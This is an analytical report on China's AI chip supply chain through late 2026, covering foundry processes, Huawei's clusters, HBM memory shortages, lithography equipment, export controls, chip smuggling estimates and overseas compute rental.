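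Accounts differ on how advanced chipmaking is at Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. Tom's Hardware reports that Hua Hong is expanding production at 28nm and 22nm with Huawei's technical help, under pressure from central and regional authorities. Reuters, citing Nikkei, lists it among the companies expanding or aiming to start production at the most advanced level available, including 7nm or even 5nm. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders. These accounts are compatible if Hua Hong makes 28nm chips now and plans to make 7nm chips later. In August 2026, James still counted SMIC as the only Chinese 7nm-class foundry.

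A licence for SMIC's N+2 process could save Hua Hong years of experiments. If Hua Hong copied the process closely enough, a designer might be able to move a chip from SMIC without redrawing the layout. But Hua Hong would need similar machines and engineers with experience of quadruple patterning, and its yields would probably be lower than SMIC's at first. The licence may matter more for its effect on export controls, because restrictions on SMIC's factories do less damage once another company knows how to run the same process.

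### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker processors mainly by using more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, mostly so that they can work together on one large AI model. It has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system and draws about four times as much electricity. Huawei connects the racks with optical links, and every chip can send data at 400 gigabytes per second without congestion, compared with 900 for Nvidia's chips within a single rack.

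The strategy works for a single system, but Huawei's system needs 768 main dies, compared with 144 for Nvidia's. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, Huawei needs about 19 wafers for the main dies and Nvidia about 5, before packaging losses. If SMIC's process has 0.26 defects per square centimetre, Huawei needs 54 wafers, or about six times as many as Nvidia per unit of computing power.

The extra electricity these chips use is a smaller problem for China than wasted dies. Nvidia's system draws very roughly 145 kilowatts, so Huawei's draws about 580, around 300 more than Nvidia equipment with the same computing power. Running that extra load for a year takes 2.6 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $210,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $7.7 million for the 384 processors at $20,000 each. DW cites a projection that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating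 capacity by 2030, and quotes the political scientist Ryu Yongwook, who thinks cheap energy partly makes up for inefficient chips.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s and was due in the last quarter of 2026. Their combined peak speed on 4-bit calculations equals that of about 1,200 B300s, which would fill 17 Nvidia racks, while the SuperPoD would need 128 racks for its processors alone. Huawei advertises a link speed of about 1 terabyte per second per chip in each direction, but a system this large can't give every pair of chips that speed at once, because data for a distant chip passes through shared switches and may have to wait there.

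This matters more for some tasks than others. Some AI models are made up of many specialised parts, only a few of which handle each piece of text. Huawei can spread those parts over many chips, and the messages between them are small, so slower links do less harm. Training is harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run. Immature software may have been as much to blame as the hardware, but larger systems also need more software to keep all the chips busy and have more parts that can fail.

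Clustering therefore makes up for weak chips only where Huawei has enough of them. It does not raise China's total computing power, which depends on the number of processors and how powerful each one is. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 provide less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships.

Huawei can probably get enough dies for a few SuperPoDs. If each wafer yields 50 good dies and 75% of them survive packaging, one SuperPoD requires about 440 wafers, less than a day's output at 20,000 wafers a month. A smaller designer without Huawei's priority at SMIC may struggle to get even that many. For Huawei, the 8,192 sets of fast memory are harder to get than the dies.

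## Memory, machines and expertise that Chinese factories still need

Three foreign companies make almost all of the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung earned 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron earned 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A Chinese designer that moves from TSMC to SMIC still needs this memory for its AI processors, and SMIC still needs Dutch, Japanese and American machines, so leaving TSMC shifts part of the dependence to other countries.

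### How HBM is made

An AI model that writes text has to read its stored numbers from memory for every word or part of a word it produces. A model with 70 billion numbers of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Huawei advertises a memory speed of 1.6 terabytes per second for the Ascend 950PR and 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT, so the 950PR could read the whole model about 23 times a second and the 950DT about 57 times. An operator can serve many users with each reading, but each reply can grow by only one word or part of a word per reading.

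HBM reaches these speeds because thousands of short vertical connections carry data at once. Manufacturers make dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM), etch holes through the silicon and fill them with copper. They then grind the dies thinner than a human hair, stack them on a base die that controls the flow of data, and bond the layers. HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell, has eight or twelve memory dies per stack (Tom's Hardware, *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*).

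One bad layer can ruin a whole memory stack. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, has an HBM3E yield of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources. If these figures describe finished eight-layer stacks, which the sources don't specify, CXMT gets each layer right about 84% of the time and SK Hynix about 96%. At CXMT's rate, only one twelve-layer stack in eight would work.

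### The December 2024 control and the Korean stockpile

Chinese companies could legally buy HBM from Korea until the end of 2024. On 2 December BIS issued a rule covering stacks whose data rate divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The law firm Covington explains that the foreign direct product rule extends this control to stacks made outside the United States, and that BIS presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies.

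The older HBM2E stacks in Huawei's Ascend 910C deliver about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 mm², or about 4.2 gigabytes per second per mm². That is also too high for the rule's main exception, which lets companies from the United States and certain partner countries ship stacks below 3.3 directly to a packaging site.

Suppliers had until 31 December to comply with most of the rule, so Chinese buyers had one last month to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had acquired 13 million memory stacks, mainly from Samsung. Each 910C chip uses eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips, or 1.2 million if a quarter fail in packaging.

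Huawei has probably used most of this stock. If it made 653,000 910Cs in 2025, as SemiAnalysis forecast, it used about 7 million stacks on them, including those lost in packaging. The single-die 910Bs of 2024 and 2025, with four stacks each, used about 2.6 million more. The remaining 3.4 million would be enough for about 320,000 finished 910Cs, fewer than the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026. If Huawei made only half as many 910Cs in 2025 as SemiAnalysis forecast, the remaining stock would easily cover Epoch AI's 2026 figure.

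Smuggling may have added to the supply. BIS classifies an HBM stack built into a processor by the processor's performance, not by the HBM limit. Patel and colleagues alleged that intermediaries exploited this by attaching HBM to a cheap logic die, shipping the package to China and removing the memory there. Reuters' sources say Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy through unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times more.

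### CXMT's progress and Huawei's own memory

CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, among them and reports that small-scale production has begun. Reuters reported on 28 October that limited production would start within two months. Both reports could be right if the first batches were trial runs. In tests, the samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, and people familiar with CXMT estimate that the company is three to five years behind the leading makers.

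A lack of money is unlikely to hold CXMT back. It raised 57.9 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in July 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports a net profit of 132 billion yuan for the first nine months of the year. But ordinary DRAM is so profitable that CXMT has little commercial reason to use its wafers for HBM while three-quarters of its HBM output fails. Its main business had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026. CXMT's prospectus doesn't list an HBM project, so pressure from Beijing and Chinese AI companies may influence its HBM production more than profit does.

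Export controls also limit the equipment CXMT can get. The December 2024 rule counts DRAM as advanced if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre or has memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres. Companies need licences to supply controlled tools for making such DRAM. CXMT has no EUV machines and uses quadruple patterning to form its finest features, as SMIC does.

Huawei designs its own memory for the Ascend 950 but has no memory factory and has not said who makes it. CXMT has sent Huawei HBM3 samples. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company reportedly backed by Huawei, is building a DRAM line, but the analyst Jim Handy told Tom's Hardware he doubted that its 28nm process could make HBM. Huawei could also be using foreign dies from the stockpile and still call the memory its own. A teardown could show who made the dies.

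Huawei announced 128 gigabytes of memory for the 950PR processor, but the Atlas 350 card that uses it has 112. The difference may reflect a shortage, or Huawei may switch off part of the memory so that it can sell packages with a fault.

### How many processors the memory allows

The 950DT needs 144 gigabytes of fast memory. HBM3E dies usually hold 3 gigabytes, so each processor needs 48 working dies, arranged in either six stacks of eight or four stacks of twelve. A wafer holds very roughly 500 such dies. If 25% end up in working stacks, one wafer provides enough memory for about 2.6 processors, before packaging losses.

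Tom's Hardware reports two planned sources of Chinese HBM. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, with no confirmed output. CXMT aims to open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2026 with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. A unit could be a wafer or a finished stack, and the estimate depends heavily on which it is. The table assumes full production and that 75% of processors survive packaging.

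| Source of memory | Share of dies in working stacks | Ascend 950DTs per year |
|---|---|---|
| XMC, 3,000 wafers a month | 25% | 70,000 |
| CXMT, if a unit is an eight-layer stack | Already counted | 45,000 |
| CXMT, if a unit is a wafer | 25% | 700,000 |
| CXMT, if a unit is a wafer | 70% | 2 million |

The figure of 30,000 a month more likely refers to wafers than stacks, because a plant worth at least 17.1 billion yuan would be far too expensive for so few stacks. The plant will need time to reach full output. If it averages half its capacity in 2027 and yields stay near 25%, it could supply memory for about 350,000 950DTs, or fewer if other Chinese designs get a share. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 for 2026, though the 2026 chips must rely largely on other memory.

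CXMT already has plenty of DRAM wafers. A million 950DTs would take about 43,000 wafers a month at a 25% yield, or a seventh of the roughly 300,000 that its three factories can process. Turning those wafers into working stacks is harder, and better bonding could raise output much faster than building new DRAM factories would.

Huawei can also avoid some of the shortage. The 950PR's slower, cheaper memory is enough for the first stage of answering a question, when the chip processes the user's text and speed depends more on arithmetic than on memory. Some Chinese chips for running finished models use ordinary phone memory. But large training chips still need HBM, and memory costs have already pushed up AI chip prices. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised theirs by 20% to 50%.

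### Packaging without TSMC

Chinese companies can already do the basic work of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method. The wiring that links the processor to its HBM is far coarser than that in a 7nm die, so a factory can make it with mature equipment. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and the packaging company JCET, offers this type of packaging. In its listing prospectus, the company claims it earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from such packaging in 2024. JCET and Tongfu, two of China's largest packaging companies, are developing similar processes, and Tongfu has worked with CXMT on HBM samples.

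No reliable figure for China's total packaging capacity is available, but Huawei's output gives a rough idea. If each Ascend processor needs about 1,500 mm² of fine wiring, a wafer holds around 30. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million processors for 2026 would then require about 5,600 wafers a month, including those used for the quarter of processors that fail. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at around 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Chinese packaging capacity seems sufficient for the dies and memory that Huawei can get, but it would need to grow several times over if either became plentiful.

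TechInsights recommends smaller dies for better yields, but they make packaging harder because every extra die adds connections that can fail. Packaging companies also still need foreign supplies, such as bonding machines and the insulating film in the package base, which comes mainly from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. The December 2024 rule also restricts design software for packages that combine several chips.

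### The DUV machines already in China

ASML, a Dutch company, makes most of the DUV machines that SMIC needs for its advanced chips. The newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad puts the number running in China at more than 300, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Most of them presumably make mature chips or memory.

Advanced production needs few immersion machines, the DUV type with water under the lens. If a 7nm-class wafer takes 40 exposures on these machines, one that handles 280 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time could complete all 40 for about 4,000 wafers a month. Five would be enough for 20,000 wafers a month. Even if a real factory needed three times as many machines, a ban on new sales would take years to reduce SMIC's present output.

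A ban on parts and service would do more damage. A DUV machine's laser produces light in a gas-filled chamber that wears out. If the laser fires 6,000 pulses a second for half the day, a chamber good for 60 billion pulses lasts less than eight months. The factory also has to replace optical parts and recalibrate the machine, or successive patterns drift out of alignment. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) claims that Chinese factories have stockpiled three years' worth of scanners and that yields would degrade 12 to 18 months after service ended. It gives no source for either claim, but the second is plausible. Factories could strip spare machines for parts, which would delay the decline but use up the stockpile.

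### Dutch, Japanese and American controls

| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | United States | American tools and support for advanced plants in China |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's better immersion DUV machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models |
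| December 2024 | United States | More foreign-made tools, software and memory |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection machines |

The December 2024 rule could in principle apply to almost any modern chipmaking machine, because US jurisdiction can cover a foreign machine that contains even one chip made with American-designed equipment, and nearly all do. BIS also listed 140 more organisations and gave an especially strict designation to 16 entities, including SMIC affiliates and Huawei-linked companies. But it exempted many shipments from countries with comparable controls, which left the Netherlands and Japan to decide on their companies' exports.

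Washington also restricted ways to get more output from old machines. Covington lists controls on software for multiple patterning and technology designed to raise the hourly output of certain DUV machines by more than 1%. Such improvements matter to SMIC because its finest layers need many extra steps.

The MATCH Act, a bill with support from both American parties, would go further and bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China. According to IO+, up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November 2026, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risks. ASML's finance chief argues that the law would push China to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has a commercial interest in making this argument, since China accounted for about 16% of its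 net sales in the first half of 2026, but that does not make the argument wrong.

### Chinese-made equipment

China's best substitute for an ASML immersion machine comes from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. It absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. MERICS notes that SMIC had begun testing a Yuliangsheng machine by September 2025.

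Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* on plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the expected customers. Two days later, DIGITIMES reported in *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that tests at 28nm had begun.

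Even a small number of these machines could matter. At half ASML's speed and 60% uptime, one machine could serve about 1,500 wafers a month under the 40-exposure assumption used above, so fourteen would cover 20,000. Precision is harder to achieve, because a machine good enough for 28nm chips may misplace the extra cuts and exposures that SMIC's 7nm-class process needs. Potkin's source says the machine remains far from matching ASML's models. JP Morgan analysts say high-volume production also depends on speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

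Chinese companies have got further with other machines. Naura, the country's largest equipment maker, sells tools for etching, depositing thin films and cleaning wafers. AMEC specialises in etching and says TSMC has used its machines at 5nm. SMIC's reliance on multiple patterning increases demand for these tools. SiCarrier is trying to cover most of the production line, but proving a machine in a factory is much harder than showing it at a trade fair. Chinese companies are weaker in inspection and measurement tools, and much of the light-sensitive coating for advanced chips comes from Japan.

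### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine earlier that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to two people with knowledge of the project. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

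The government aimed to produce working chips with the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The main weakness was the optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. An institute in Changchun had, however, brought the EUV light into the prototype's optical system.

The machine also depended on foreign parts. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, and used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Intermediaries sometimes hid the final buyer. This approach is practical for building one prototype but poorly suited to making dozens of identical machines. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling parts from DUV and EUV machines while a camera filmed each desk.

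Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Its executive Richard Yu said in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei had just launched a phone with a folded Kirin chip, the stacked design described earlier, so it evidently does not intend to wait for EUV.

Also that month, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by people from a Tsinghua University laboratory, displayed an EUV light source rather than a full machine. Its claimed output is more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company did not switch it on at the fair and that nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Langdao expects to take three to five years to commercialise its technology. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного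 источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that Langdao's more powerful model has only passed a proof of principle, and that SMIC's investment arm is among the company's backers.

### From a light source to volume production

1. The source has to become far more powerful. ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* puts the commercial requirement at roughly 500 watts. Langdao's laser turns about 2% of its energy into EUV light, so 500 watts would take a 25-kilowatt laser even if the optics collected all the light.
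2. It must run for long periods without tin from the light source fouling the mirror that collects the light. Langdao claims just over 100 hours of continuous operation.
3. The machine needs extremely accurate mirrors, because ordinary lenses absorb EUV light. If each of ten reflections keeps 68% of the light, 2% gets through. At 60% per reflection, only 0.6% does.
4. The mask and wafer must move together in a vacuum, and each layer must line up with the last to within a few nanometres.
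5. Chinese suppliers must provide EUV masks, light-sensitive coatings and inspection tools, or find foreign ones willing to sell.
6. Engineers have to print test patterns, then working transistors, then complete chips at a tolerable yield.
7. The manufacturer must build many machines that behave alike, and keep them running with spare parts and trained staff.

The Shenzhen team had a light source and some optics working together but had not completed step 6. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Its early machines had sources of about 11 watts in 2012, and it introduced 250-watt sources in 2018 and 2019. If Langdao's 15 watts were equivalent to the 2012 figure, it would have a production source around 2033 at the same pace. Langdao is probably further behind, because it seems to measure power where the light is produced, before losses in the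 collector.

China could move faster than ASML did because it knows the method works and has hired people who made it work. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and only a matter of time. The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within the next decade. Both views are compatible with a working chip around 2030, because step 7 would still remain after a prototype produced one chip. Volume production before the mid-2030s looks unlikely.

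### Engineers from TSMC

A foundry needs people who know which combination of temperatures, gases and timings makes a process work. SMIC, founded in 2000, hired many of them from Taiwan. TSMC sued it in 2003, alleging that SMIC had recruited more than 100 of its employees and obtained trade secrets. In 2005, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million to settle the case. It settled a second case in 2009, agreeing to give TSMC $200 million and a stake in SMIC.

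Liang Mong-song is the most important of these engineers. He left TSMC in 2009, joined Samsung, and became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. Taiwanese courts found he had passed TSMC secrets to Samsung and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but the order did not stop him from joining SMIC. In a 2020 resignation letter, which he appears to have withdrawn later, he said his team of more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28nm to 7nm development in about three years. The size of the team suggests that his own knowledge mattered most for choosing a direction and avoiding dead ends.

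Nikkei reported in 2020 that two other new Chinese chip projects had hired more than 100 experienced TSMC engineers and managers. Experienced staff were not enough for one of them, HSMC in Wuhan, which collapsed without producing advanced chips. Reuters reported that Beijing's wider drive to recruit experts working abroad offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan.

Taiwan has tightened its law in response. Since 2022, people who take certain key technologies abroad face up to 12 years in prison. In March 2025 investigators said they were examining 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment, and alleged that SMIC had used a Samoan company as cover for a Taiwanese office.

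In 2017 prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer with copying 28nm documents for a job at Shanghai Huali, part of China's Hua Hong group. But the best-known recent trade-secret case involves a Japanese equipment supplier, Tokyo Electron. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets of TSMC's 2nm process to help that company. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to stealing a Micron trade secret, in a case over DRAM memory technology for China's Fujian Jinhua.

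Former TSMC engineers may become less useful to SMIC. TSMC switched to EUV after its first 7nm process, so few of its staff have used quadruple patterning on wiring as fine as N+3's. Former staff could still help with defects, transistor design and factory organisation, but SMIC now has to solve some problems that TSMC avoided by buying EUV machines.

### Taiwan's 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC

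In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries to its list of restricted buyers of strategic high-tech goods. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to send them these goods. The listing changed little for TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but it mattered more to smaller suppliers. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that Taiwanese companies were helping to build and equip chip plants linked to Huawei.

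The listing also gives Taiwan a control that does not depend on Washington. If the United States relaxed its own rules for Huawei, Taiwanese exporters would still need Taipei's permission. But the listing is not a complete ban, and it does not stop engineers from taking jobs in China.

### Foreign inputs and Chinese substitutes

| Input | Main foreign source | Chinese substitute | Gap in late 2026 | Evidence |
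|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT; Huawei's own designs | Three to five years; yields of 20–30% against about 70% | Unnamed sources in Reuters and Asianet Newsable; no public teardown |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | SJ Semiconductor, JCET, Tongfu | Mainly volume and yield | Ascends on sale; capacity is a rough estimate |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Aishengna, with SMEE and Yuliangsheng teams | Tests at 28nm; no proven 7nm-class production | One source in Potkin; DIGITIMES |
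| EUV machines | ASML | Shenzhen prototype; Langdao light source | Probably about ten years to volume production | Unnamed sources in Reuters; Langdao's unverified claims |
| Etching and deposition | American and Japanese toolmakers | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier | Smaller than in lithography; varies by tool | Sales to factories; companies' own claims |
| Parts and service for DUV machines | ASML and its suppliers | Salvaged parts, local repair | Yields might fall within 12–18 months of a cut-off | Unsourced claim in IO+ |
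| Process expertise | Former TSMC and ASML staff | Engineers trained at SMIC and Huawei | Small for DUV, large for EUV | Court cases; SMIC's N+3 chips; Reuters |

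## Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and used by Chinese companies

Nvidia processors come already packaged with memory, so Chinese companies that can get them avoid the shortages that hold back Huawei. But TSMC makes the processor dies, so these companies still depend on Taiwan indirectly, as do Chinese companies that rent Nvidia processors in Malaysia.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* incorrectly says that TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, H20 and H200, in China. Hopper uses TSMC's 5nm generation, and TSMC's Nanjing plant makes nothing more advanced than 16nm.

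### The H20 and Beijing's security worry

Nvidia spent several years designing chips to fit American export limits. After the October 2022 rule, it sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips. The United States restricted both a year later, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the H20's arithmetic speed at about 15% of the H200's. The H20's fast memory still makes it suitable for running trained models.

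ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100-equivalents measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a similar figure and values the sales at almost $18 billion, or roughly $12,000 per chip.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then limited imports. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator was concerned that someone abroad could track the chips or switch them off, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported AI chips. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers.

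The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia would have put its whole foreign business at risk by hiding one. Still, a buyer can't rule out a hidden function by inspecting a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors, so it had a reason to discourage H20 purchases even if it believed Nvidia.

### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

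The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing export applications case by case.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for exporting the H200 to China. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25% tariff when they entered the country. Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. This last condition partly concerns TSMC, because the H200 and Blackwell both use its 5nm generation, where capacity is scarce.

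Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. Reuters, as cited by Financial Express, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had more computing power than all the AI processors that ChinaTalk thinks China had legally bought from Nvidia and AMD by early 2026.

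The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that equals 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the reported stock may be too high.

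On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The sales had made up only about 2% of its quarterly revenue. Nvidia's decision cut off a legal source of chips for Chinese buyers, although American licensing policy still allowed the sales.

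### Smuggled processors

The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell processors to China, but smugglers bring them in. Epoch AI estimates that China had received 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI blended two estimates and gave more weight to the one that follows chips out of legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and other schemes have gone unnoticed. In simplified form,

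smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 chips allegedly smuggled reached China, and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled to China is 282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 564,000. A detection rate of 80% would reduce the total to 176,000, and a rate of 10% would raise it to 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 and a similar range. The detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

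Epoch AI also estimated sales inside China at about 700,000 chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips a month and others with orders for thousands.

The two results are close, but they share some evidence. Epoch AI's sales model draws on an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used the same estimate as the starting point for its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. A single court case raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

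In that case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages in it suggest that at least half of the hardware did.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have been in storage or in transit, so the difference does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Unnamed sources in *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, allege that Megaspeed arranged for billions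 of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips to go to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of diversion by Megaspeed.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If the Megaspeed claims proved false, the list's total would fall by about 40%.

There is also technical evidence that Chinese developers have used Blackwells. According to The Indian Express, a study found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns can't show that the chips were smuggled, because a model trained on rented Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably contain them too.

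### Renting processors abroad

A Chinese company that rents processors sends its code and data to a foreign data centre and downloads the finished model. The chips never enter China, so controls on shipping them there don't prevent the rental.

Chinese companies get access to Nvidia chips outside China through deals that Carnegie Endowment described in May 2026 as neither secret nor illegal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years.

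Nobody has a reliable count of the chips involved. ChinaTalk estimated about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, by adding up known projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. Her upper figure includes everything left for commercial rent after subtracting processors that other users had bought or reserved, so China is very unlikely to have rented close to that many. She thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate.

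Delays in sending data over long distances seem unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites them as its reason for doubt. During training, the heavy data traffic is between processors in the same data centre, so the distance to Beijing matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

### The limit of about 750 H100s

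The main part of the November 2026 rule targets this rental business. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its export restrictions.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the measure of computing power described earlier. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

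12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 B200s, or 223 of the newer B300s, are enough to exceed the TPP limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the limit.

A company can still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At the same efficiency, 757 of these chips would need about five months to train it. Flagship models now generally take far more computing power, and few laboratories could wait that long for each training run.

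Renting 700 processors in each of ten places would not solve the problem, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, even if only a digital connection links them. Clusters that work independently could be used to answer users' questions, but they would be of little use for training one large model.

Chip suppliers must collect evidence that a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the centre refuses or can't provide it, the supplier must resolve the doubt or assume the sale needs a licence. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive (National Law Review, 2026). Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS will judge each application separately. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social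 media, which gives companies like ByteDance some leeway.

BIS also argues that many of the earlier rental deals were never legal. Since 2023 its rules have restricted advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, and it now says this included chips sent to data centres that mainly served such a company. The Carnegie Endowment and Epoch AI had described renting as generally permitted. BIS's reading could expose operators to penalties for contracts they had good reason to think were lawful.

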